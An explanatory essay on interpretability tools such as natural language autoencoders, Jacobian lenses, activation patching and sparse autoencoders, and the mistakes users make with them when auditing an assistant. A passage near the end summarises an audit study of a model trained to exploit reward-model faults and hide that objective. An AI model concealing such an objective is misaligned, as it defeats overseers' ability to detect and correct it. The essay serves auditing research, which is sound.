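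In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They searched the training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with untranslated answers. An outsider with an open-weight model usually can't confirm a suspicion this way, because they have only the NLA, but it can still help. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA but no training data found a planted motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent with other tools.

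On Neuronpedia, the user picks a demonstration or types a chat, selects a token and reads the explanation. The page, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that explanations can be wrong. The site launched with NLAs for Gemma 3 27B, at layer 41, and Llama 3.3 70B, at layer 53. Scripts are limited to 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens each (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026), so the home user could get the last token of each of her hundred prompts explained within the hour. A volunteer later added an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It handles simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's developers couldn't get it to show planning in poetry.

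The website would again translate activations from Google's model, not from her assistant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well to retrained versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. If the company built the assistant from Gemma 3 27B, she could download that model's NLA and try it on the assistant. If the company started from a smaller Gemma, that NLA wouldn't work because the activations have a different length. Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

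### When a fluent description is wrong

The rabbit explanation also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these inventions confabulations and found that they are usually related to the text's subject, which makes them easy to believe.

A feature's automatic label can be wrong too, but the user can ignore it and read the texts that activate the feature. An NLA explanation has no such texts behind it, only the activation, and the home user turned to an NLA because she could not interpret activations herself.

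Suppose the NLA describes the assistant's state just before it chooses a shop:

- The text compares two online shops with equal ratings.
- Marlow is the established seller with dependable delivery.
- The customer is buying a birthday present.

She can check the first and third claims against her prompt, and the third is false. The second is the one she cares about, but she can't use the prompt to confirm that the assistant represents Marlow this way. The researchers had the same difficulty, so their analysis of confabulations covers only claims about the input text, because nobody has a list of what the model believes.

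Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some rules for reading explanations. Broad themes are right more often than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. In this example, the user would read the explanations for the last ten tokens and count how many mention dependable delivery. The user can also delete one claim and check how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The error might rise from 0.30 to 0.36 without the claim about delivery, but only to 0.31 without the one about the birthday present. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the results were so noisy that the researchers consider this a weak test of any single claim. Before they fully trust a finding, they look for support from an independent method, such as steering, an attribution graph or a reworded prompt.

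Later work supports their caution about reconstruction. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model had to use explanations to tell the true account of an activation from false ones. When the false accounts described other activations, the true one won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, it won only 56 to 64 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a plausible reason: a description can contain enough to pick out the right activation even if one of its clauses is false, so the reconstruction test won't expose the error. The reconstructor may need only "Two online shops with equal ratings", even if the next sentence is wrong about Marlow. An intervention is a better test because it changes the state and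 shows whether the model responds as the description predicts.

Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score is the main criterion NLA users apply. Users also see this score when they download an NLA. For instance, the model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives an explained variance of 0.752. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks. A newcomer who picks the version with the highest reconstruction score may therefore not get the best one for an audit.

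Researchers have not settled how large the problem is or how to fix it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, treat growing confabulation as a problem to solve. Their version, Flow-NLA, learns the range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting a single activation. They report that it curbed the growth of confabulation on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models while keeping the explanations as useful. Bazzani and Mossing also developed an extension that reduces false claims, and another that lets an NLA use activations from several layers and positions.

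### Reading an activation with the model's own vocabulary

Lenses leave less room for invention because no second language model writes the answer. A model gets its logits by rescaling the final residual stream and multiplying it by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix W. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does the same with the stream h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

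Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result ranks the whole vocabulary as if that layer were the model's last. The method works only if the layer already stores a concept in the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the readouts are unreliable in early layers and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

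Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It adds one step, a matrix J that translates from the earlier layer to the last:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at this layer at position t), with t′ ≥ t

A Jacobian records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If the averaged Jacobian, J, leaves an activation unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

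With a stream of two numbers and no rescaling, the difference is easy to see. Say the output direction of "reliable" is (1, 0), that of "cheap" is (0, 1), and the activation is (1, 3). The logit lens gives "reliable" a score of 1 and "cheap" a score of 3. But suppose the later layers, on average, turn most of the second number into the first:

first number: 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9

second number: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

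The Jacobian lens therefore ranks "reliable" first.

The researchers tested the lens by changing what it showed. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely words in 88 per cent of trials.

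This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens shows, but the lens shows only a small part of what the activations contain. At most about 25 lens directions were meaningfully active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance. The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model. The standard version also has entries only for single tokens, so "Marlow" has no entry if it is two tokens.

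Others have repeated some of this work on open-weight models. A set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability work. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* mentions that many of the key results hold for Qwen3.6-27B.

In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced Neuronpedia pages for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, along with ready-made lenses for 36 models. The user types a prompt and sees the top words at the model's intermediate layers. For "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the page shows "spiders" at the top, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Users can also swap concepts, though it is easy to steer small models too hard.

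If "trusted" or "reliable" appeared near the top of the lens's output just before the assistant picked Marlow, the home user would have a useful lead, which she could test with a swap. She would have to check which model her lens was fitted on. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the researchers noticed that Neuronpedia's lens for their Gemma model was fitted on the base version, so they fitted a new one on the chat version with 100 short texts. She could do the same for her assistant.

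### A replication that failed on GPT-2

A self-described beginner posted an online comparison of the two lenses on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). An AI system helped write all the code. New versions of PyTorch no longer supported the beginner's Intel Mac, so the beginner rebuilt the method instead of running Anthropic's code, and may have introduced a mistake while rebuilding it.

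Two checks gave evidence against one. When J was set to the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, the new lens matched the logit lens exactly. The beginner also changed activations slightly, ran the real network and compared the resulting change with the computed Jacobian. The largest relative error was 0.00000084. This check needed 64-bit numbers because, with 32 bits, rounding errors hid small changes in GPT-2's large activations.

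The beginner then recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 would output next, on 60 new prompts. The logit lens was better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with a virtual tie at the last. It was also better at predicting the following five tokens. Several further tests looked for an explanation:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for the Jacobian lens |
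|---|---|---|
| Too few texts | 150 texts instead of 30 | Worse at all 11 layers |
| Common tokens distort the ranks | Subtract the model's built-in preference for them | Worse at all 11 layers |
| The first tokens of each text distort J | Skip 0, 16 or 32 of them | Average rank in early layers improves from 8,320 to 1,937 to 408, still worse at all 11 layers |
| Small entries in J are noise | Keep only the largest 1 per cent | Better at 7 of 11 layers |

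The good score in the last row was misleading. Across all 60 prompts, the trimmed lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is common, so it scores well whatever the prompt. The entries left in J after trimming mostly belonged to a few dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have extreme values. The beginner discovered this by reading the tokens as well as checking the score.

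The idea of testing for common tokens came from a reader of Anthropic's paper, who had commented that token frequency partly explains the lens's output. The beginner measured almost the same correlation as the reader (0.66 against 0.67). In another discussion of the paper, one reader called the lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, and another pointed out that it shows which concepts are present but little about how the model computes them.

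These checks make a coding error unlikely. They show that the program computes the derivatives and applies the formula correctly, but they don't test whether it averages over the right positions. Both checks would pass however many tokens the program skipped, and that setting changed the ranks twentyfold. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the original recipe as 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, with the first 16 skipped. Its researchers ran the fitting code unmodified on models that reuse their layers, and the readouts failed until they chose a different endpoint for the Jacobian. Too little data is a less likely cause, since 150 texts is more than *Silent Dissent* used for Gemma.

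The main problem is probably the measure. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the Jacobian lens as a prediction of the next token. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude was told to think of citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. When it was halfway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". That is a failure by the beginner's first measure, because the next token was "edly". Counting the next five tokens is fairer, but "orange" would still fail. The logit lens is also unusually hard to beat on GPT-2, where it works well, as the beginner knew from earlier research.

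The experiment therefore shows that the Jacobian lens predicts GPT-2's next words worse than the logit lens does. It doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens finds concepts that a model uses but doesn't output. For later tokens, the gap between the lenses was smaller in GPT-2 medium (about 5 to 7 units of log-probability) than in GPT-2 small (8 to 9), contrary to the beginner's conclusion that it grows with model size.

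A better test would use questions like the one about spiders and compare how highly each lens ranks the unspoken word. The model would have to be able to answer these questions, which GPT-2 small often can't. *JLence*, another reconstruction from scratch, used Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and ran on a single Mac. It included similar checks on the code, which the beginner could have copied from a repository or asked an AI system for. Testing with the spider question instead of the next token takes an understanding of what the lens is supposed to show, and the code runs equally well whether or not the beginner has that understanding.

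## Which errors can a user make while the software runs correctly?

The beginner's lens comparison went wrong because of the choice of measure, and the program gave no warning. The home user could make the same kind of error with her activation patch. The patch ran normally and restored half of the effect of Marlow's name, but what she can conclude from that depends on decisions the library left to her.

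### What a patch can locate

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) presents what Heimersheim and Nanda learned from running such experiments. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, so he knew what the tool leaves to its users. The guidance is more than two years old, but most of it follows from logic and arithmetic, so it still applies to newer models.

Activation patching can only locate what differs between two prompts. With "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", a researcher finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the second prompt is instead an Italian translation of the first, she finds the parts that process the language.

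The home user swapped Marlow for Varden, a shop she invented, so her restored share of 0.5 may reflect nothing but the familiarity of Marlow's name. If she reports that the fifteenth layer carries a preference for Marlow, she may be describing something that holds for any established shop. Other second prompts would help her tell these apart:

| Change to the prompt | What a patch can then locate |
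|---|---|
| Varden replaces Marlow | Anything that sets Marlow apart from an unknown name, including familiarity |
| Another well-known shop replaces Marlow | What the model associates with Marlow in particular |
| Marlow and Pell swap places | The effect of position and letter |
| Marlow's rating drops to 3.5 | How the model handles ratings |

The direction of the patch matters too. She copied an activation from the Marlow run into the Varden run, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring the preference back. Copying from the Varden run into the Marlow run would test whether the preference depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and they show that the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the assistant represents Marlow as familiar in one place and as reliable in another:

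| How the assistant chooses | She adds one property to the Varden run | She removes one property from the Marlow run |
|---|---|---|
| Either property is enough | The choice changes | Nothing happens |
| It needs both | Nothing happens | The choice changes |

If either property alone is enough, she could remove the features for reliability, see Marlow win as often as before, and wrongly conclude that reliability plays no part.

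Other parts of a model can also compensate for a part that the user removes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation offset about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, a component that adds 2.0 to Marlow's lead would appear to add only 0.6.

She also has to choose what to put in place of an activation. Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers is close to 40 on every text, with 41 for Marlow and 39 for Varden. Using Varden's value changes it by 2. Setting it to zero changes it by 41, and the assistant may fail because its later layers have never received such a value. She would think she had found the source of the preference when she had removed something the model needs for every sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an average over many texts slightly better than zero, and they generally prefer a value from a matched prompt. (Zero is less arbitrary for an SAE feature,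 since it means that the feature is inactive.)

### The same patch under different measures

Her score was the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this kind of measure most, but a difference can rise because the first number went up or because the second went down. In the Varden run, say the assistant gives B a probability of 70 per cent and A 26 per cent, which matches her score of −1.0. She then tries a patch that merely damages the model. A and B both fall to 2 per cent, and unrelated words get the rest. The score is now 0, so

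restored share = (0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.25

A quarter of Marlow's effect seems to have returned, although the assistant no longer answers the question. She would notice this immediately if she printed both probabilities along with the score.

Probabilities are also misleading because a component that adds the same amount to the logit difference on two prompts can look decisive on one and irrelevant on the other. When the two letters are equally likely, adding 2 to the logit difference raises A's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. When A is already at 99 per cent, the same addition raises it only to 99.9 per cent.

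Counting wins, as she did with her hundred ties, is cruder still. If five features each contribute 0.6 of a 3.0 lead, removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2.4, and Marlow still wins. She could remove each feature in turn, count 80 wins every time and wrongly conclude that none of them matters. She cares about wins as a customer, so counting them is a sensible final test of an explanation, but Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for finding one. They also advise computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

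### Information that the model may not use

Suppose she trains a probe on the assistant's activations, and it predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether the assistant will pick Marlow. Barez and colleagues warn that high accuracy shows only that the information can be read from the activations. Later layers may never use it, and the probe may rely on something correlated with it. If Marlow's offers in her old chats tended to mention next-day delivery, the probe could have learned to detect the words "next-day". She might then report that the assistant has chosen by the tenth layer, when the probe had only detected a phrase in the prompt.

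Steering avoids this problem because it changes the model, but adding a large enough vector can change almost any behavior. Suppose activations along her direction for reliable shops normally measure between −5 and 15, she adds 80, and the assistant then answers "A" every time. Marlow is always shop A in her patching prompts, so the results can't distinguish a model that strongly prefers Marlow from a broken one that can only answer "A".

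To guard against this, she can measure the direction's range on ordinary prompts and stay within it. She can also swap the shops and compare the result with that of a random direction, as she did when she removed a feature. For steering, Barez and colleagues recommend trying several strengths and looking for side effects.

### Readable features in a model that has learned nothing

Twenty texts about punctual parcels at the top of a feature's page can easily convince a user that the model has a concept of reliable shipping. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of evidence by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

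The researchers compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised copies of each. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then graded the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave every token fresh random numbers each time it occurred, scores fell to roughly chance level.

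One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the word "parcel" into similar numbers whenever it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The texts that activate the feature most strongly will all mention parcels, and its label will be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about delivery.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed, which is that features from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. In small models, random versions also scored lower than trained ones. Readable examples and a good score therefore aren't enough to establish that a feature reflects something the model learned, but the study doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The home user can check how many different words activate feature 20,417.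 If it responds only to "shipping", it gives her no reason to say that the assistant represents the idea of reliability.

A later study randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some components fixed at, or held close to, random values. In one version, each feature's direction could move at most about 37 degrees from its random start. The partly random SAEs came close to normal ones on the usual tests:

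| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most to an auditor, because a successful intervention did not distinguish an SAE with well-learned directions from one whose directions were still close to random. These SAEs were not wholly random, though, because the components that Korznikov and colleagues left free still learned from real activations, and may have learned enough to compensate for poor directions.

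Training one of these SAEs took about 12 hours on an A100, so the home user is unlikely to repeat the whole comparison. She can run a check that needs much less compute by removing random features of similar strength from the SAE she already has.

### A hundred and sixty-four false leads

Now suppose she looks for every feature that responds differently to Marlow than to another well-known shop. She runs her hundred prompts with each name and tests all 16,384 features of the smaller Gemma SAE for a difference. Of these, 20 are truly related to Marlow. At a significance level of 0.01, each unrelated feature has a 1% chance of passing the test, and the test detects half of the related ones.

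true hits = 20 × 0.5 = 10

false hits = (16,384 − 20) × 0.01 ≈ 164

share of hits that are real = 10 / (10 + 164) ≈ 0.06

About 94 per cent of the 174 features on her list are noise, although each one passed a test that sounds strict. She could easily find half a dozen features whose labels mention sponsorship, loyalty or trusted brands, and conclude that the company trained the assistant to promote Marlow.

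The list may be somewhat more accurate in practice, because many features are never active on shopping prompts and so cannot pass. If only 2,000 features are ever active, the list contains about 20 false hits, and the remaining third is real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003

This stricter threshold lets through an average of 0.05 false hits, but it also rejects almost all the real differences. If the test results follow a bell curve, a feature with a 50 per cent chance of passing at 0.01 has only about a 1.4 per cent chance at the new level. She needs more data to make up for this. Four times as many prompts would double each real difference relative to the noise, and about 11 of the 20 features would pass.

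She could instead keep the loose test as a first filter, then repeat it on a hundred new prompts for only the features on her list. About 1.6 of the 164 false hits would pass again, along with 5 of the 10 real ones.

| Procedure | Prompts | Real hits | False hits | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 164 | 6 per cent |
| Test at 0.01, repeated on new prompts | 200 | 5 | 1.6 | 75 per cent |
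| Bonferroni | 100 | 0.3 | 0.05 | usually no hits |
| Bonferroni | 400 | 11 | 0.05 | over 99 per cent |

The second procedure suits her best if she wants a few leads to follow up, and the last if she can write 400 prompts. Both assume that the prompts are independent. If she writes one sentence about headphones and changes only the price a hundred times, her prompts are closer to a single observation, and a chance effect of that sentence's wording will pass both rounds.

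The calculation depends on how many features she tested, so she has to report that number even if she describes only the five that looked interesting. Professionals often omit it. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and unreported failures among the field's persistent problems.

### How far a result extends beyond its prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports claims only about the kind of prompts the user ran. The home user's ties are in English, with prices in dollars and equal offers. If the preference appears only when someone asks for a gift, none of them will reveal it. Even within the range of her prompts, a hundred trials without a single suspicious answer are compatible with a rate of up to 3 per cent, since

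0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Rewording a sentence can change which features the home user sees, even if its meaning stays the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences for five open-weight models and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the SAEs of Gemma 3 1B, a small relative of the home user's assistant, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.55 in the worst layer, so about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.30, or about 9 features. The corresponding overlaps for GPT-2's SAE were much lower, at 0.27 and 0.05.

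An explanation based on one wording could therefore rely on features that a different wording wouldn't activate. If "arrives tomorrow" activates a different feature from "next-day delivery", the home user might remove feature 20,417 and wrongly conclude that delivery no longer influences the assistant. She should test several rewordings and base her explanation on the features that recur.

Ladner and Althoff also wanted guarantees, because trying paraphrases can only reveal failures that someone happens to try. For each sentence, they built a region containing the activations of its reworded versions and everything between them. They then looked for the smallest number δ such that, for every activation a in the region,

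largest entry of |a − SAE(a)| ≤ δ

Take a region in which the activation is a single number between 2 and 3, and an SAE that returns 0.8a + 0.3. The error is

a − (0.8a + 0.3) = 0.2a − 0.3

which runs from 0.1 at a = 2 to 0.3 at a = 3. So δ = 0.3 covers every point in the region, including points nobody tested. For a real SAE, the software cannot find δ exactly. It proves an upper limit, while a search for bad cases supplies a lower one.

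In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing error was not just a result of cautious calculation. Retraining one SAE for this purpose cut the upper limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, the researchers could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording.

Each of these guarantees covers only one layer and depends on the region chosen. That region comes from sampled activations because the software cannot yet trace every rewording through the whole model. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases. Some features should change when the model's answer changes, so the overlap figures overstate how much of the instability comes from the SAEs.

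A user who finds a mechanism in one model needs separate evidence to make claims about other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to one in another. The two mechanisms may do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same place, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of their models' weights.

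He tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting values. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all the runs, but their positions varied much more than their timing. A researcher who finds such a head in one model can expect to find one in another, though perhaps not in the same layer.

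If the company releases a new assistant based on another model, "feature 20,417 in layer 15" will no longer identify the feature the home user found. She could keep her hypothesis that ideas about reliability affect the choice of shop, but she would have to test it again. If the new version comes from the same Gemma model, her old feature is a reasonable place to start, because the two versions share most of their training.

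### When the feature isn't there

She might search the SAE for anything related to Marlow, find nothing, and conclude that the assistant gives Marlow no special treatment. This is probably the most dangerous mistake in an audit, because it can clear a model that does give Marlow special treatment.

Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can easily lack a feature. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which would reassure most users. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions.

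These numbers look worse than the detection scores in SynthSAEBench, but the two measure different things. Korznikov and colleagues counted how many concepts had a feature at all, while the detection scores measure how well existing features detect their concepts. The recovery rate also depends heavily on the artificial data. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, and another design found 3 out of 3,200. The results therefore don't show that the SAE for a particular Gemma model misses nine concepts out of ten. But the bias towards common directions fits the expectation that a small retailer will have no feature of its own.

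Ladner and Althoff point out that even an SAE that reconstructs the model's activations accurately can have too few features to represent an unsafe one.

The home user can test without the sparse autoencoder (SAE) by patching the whole activation, which includes whatever the SAE's features leave out. If the full patch restores half of the effect and all the active features together restore a tenth, the features miss most of what she is looking for. Her original count of wins, which established the preference, doesn't depend on features either.

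### What can go on a checklist

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions. Their survey gives formulas for large studies, but the home user could run a small version of each:

| Dimension | Question | A check on the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Rank ten features by score, remove each one, and compare the two rankings |
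| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the features account for? | Count the ties in which removing them clearly reduces Marlow's lead |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Reword the prompts and use a second SAE |
| Causal validity | Are the features necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, keep only them, and test other shops |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model? | Ask a friend to predict new choices with and without it |

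They advise researchers to define the behaviour and the baselines first, then report all five results, including the bad ones. They acknowledge that the formulas are not the only correct ones and that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary.

A simple case shows how much this leaves open. The survey's necessity score is the share of performance that disappears when the user removes a component. Without feature 20,417, Marlow drops from 80 wins to 60:

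necessity = 1 − 60 / 80 = 0.25

But a neutral assistant would also pick Marlow in about 50 of 100 ties. If she counts only the wins above 50, the preference drops from 30 to 10:

necessity = 1 − 10 / 30 ≈ 0.67

The feature accounts for a quarter of Marlow's wins, or two-thirds of the preference for Marlow. The second figure answers her question, but she has to realise that 50 wins would mean no preference.

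Many of the precautions in this section would fit on a single page. A newcomer can swap the order of the shops, patch in both directions, print both probabilities, remove random features, keep some prompts for a second test, and write down how many features she examined. Software could do several of these automatically. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for activation patching whose early version gave misleading results when a prompt ended in a space, which led two testers to lose confidence in it. The developers made the tool clean up such spaces, so users no longer need to know about the problem.

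Failed patches are harder to write rules for. Lincroft and colleagues observe that a researcher can use a patch with no effect to decide what to try next, whereas a learner can't distinguish that result from one caused by a bad prompt or a broken tool. Part of the researcher's skill can become a rule, which is to try the same procedure on an effect that is certainly there. The home user could lower Marlow's rating to 3.5 and check that her patch detects the difference. If it doesn't, its failure to detect a preference for Marlow is weak evidence that none exists.

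Other judgements are hard to put in a checklist because each control rules out one alternative explanation, and somebody has to think of that explanation first. The home user can follow an instruction to vary the contrast prompt, but the checklist's author could not have known that Varden, unlike Marlow, is unknown. Similarly, the specificity test needs a list of other behaviours to measure, and she has to guess which ones the feature might affect. Lincroft and colleagues note that the limits of a result do not appear in a tool's output, and that experts supply them from practice. Users still need this tacit expertise after the routine precautions are written down. If the home user never thought of familiarity, she could complete every checklist item with Varden as her only contrast and still publish a false claim about Marlow.

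## What happens when people use these tools?

A checklist cannot ensure that the home user considers familiarity. Researchers have to watch people use these tools to learn whether they consider such things in time. Researchers have watched specialists, trained researchers and members of the public, but gave each group a different task.

### Specialists and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an audit as a game. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where the grading is faulty. They invented 52 grading faults, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in made-up documents that they added to the training data. They also trained the model not to reveal that it was seeking high scores.

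Four teams of researchers, who did not know the model's objective, had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts meant to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

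The successful teams had the data as well as the SAEs, and the data contained documents describing the faults, so the SAEs alone may not explain their success. A feature may suggest what to search for, but the search can then turn up a document that reveals the answer. Luck could also explain the result, since only one team had less access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team.

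The home user's access lies between the two, because she has the weights but not the company's data. No team in the game had that level of access. No team was made up of beginners either, so we can't tell from the game how much experience helped the winners. The game does show that specialists with generous access could find one planted objective in one model within days.

### Trained researchers with an unfamiliar tool

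Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested people who knew the method but not the software. Their tool, SAEfarer, displays the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of text classifiers. The classifier in the study sorted news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and the SAE represented each token's activation with eight of its 6,144 features.

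SAEfarer helps users choose which features to read by ranking them according to the classifier's mistakes. To find out why science articles end up under Business, the user ranks each feature by

share = science articles filed under Business that activate the feature / all articles that activate it

If a feature is active in 200 articles and 30 of them are science articles filed under Business, 15 per cent of its articles are misfiled in this way. If the rate across all articles is only 2 per cent, the feature is worth examining. The home user could similarly rank her own features by how often Marlow wins when each one is active. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that such a ranking shows only a correlation, so she would still have to intervene on the top-ranked features.

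Five PhD students took part, all working on interpretability or explainability and familiar with SAEs. In a two-hour video call, each student watched a presentation on SAEs, followed a tutorial and tried a practice model, with questions that checked whether they could read the charts. They then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier, with a few suggested questions, such as which features are associated with its mistakes.

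The students liked the rankings, but several had trouble interpreting features. SAEfarer showed only a few words on either side of the most active token. Some features had high error rates on articles that any reader might have found hard to classify, and the students couldn't tell from the snippets whether the classifier was wrong or the article's label was.

The same snippets made feature activations hard to reproduce. A student could paste one into a test box to see whether the feature responded, but the activations did not always match the original example. The classifier had processed the whole article, and words outside the snippet can affect a feature. A failed test could therefore mean either that the student had misunderstood the feature or that the snippet left out words that affected it. The home user can avoid this problem by testing whole prompts.

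A feature can also have a clear meaning only when it activates strongly. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature that activates most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also to the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Someone who read only the top texts for each feature would give both features names that are too narrow.

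The students also doubted the SAEs themselves. One, who did not rate them highly, thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Most wanted to see every feature active on a given text, much as Neuronpedia's prompt search allows, and three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them.

SAEfarer averaged 79 out of 100, a "good" score, on a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. That is encouraging for the interface, but it doesn't measure whether anyone reached a correct conclusion. The researchers had not planted a fault in the classifier, so there was no right answer to compare with. Even if they had, five people would have been too few to estimate a success rate.

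The students' complaints are more informative than the score because they show what training adds. The students noticed that an example failed to reproduce, and suspected the SAE or the category labels. A newcomer might have accepted the same feature without question, but SAEfarer has not been tested on people unfamiliar with SAEs.

### The public and a chart of personality traits

In the largest studies, users did not work with the libraries themselves. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, describes a chart that shows people how a chatbot is likely to behave before they talk to it. The researchers recorded the chatbot's activations with TransformerLens, chose the layer and checked the measurements, so users only had to look at the result.

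The chart covers eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or sycophantic and honest. For each pair, the researchers had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, answer questions under instructions to show one trait or its opposite. The difference between the average activations gave them a direction b for the pair. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the software takes the activation a at their last token and computes

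score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

If a is (2, 1) and b is (3, 4), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The software then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

Eighty Americans recruited online each wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to support people through difficult times. They guessed how strongly it would show each trait and then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. They could revise the instructions at any time. Forty-two of them saw the chart before they chatted, while the others saw only a list of definitions.

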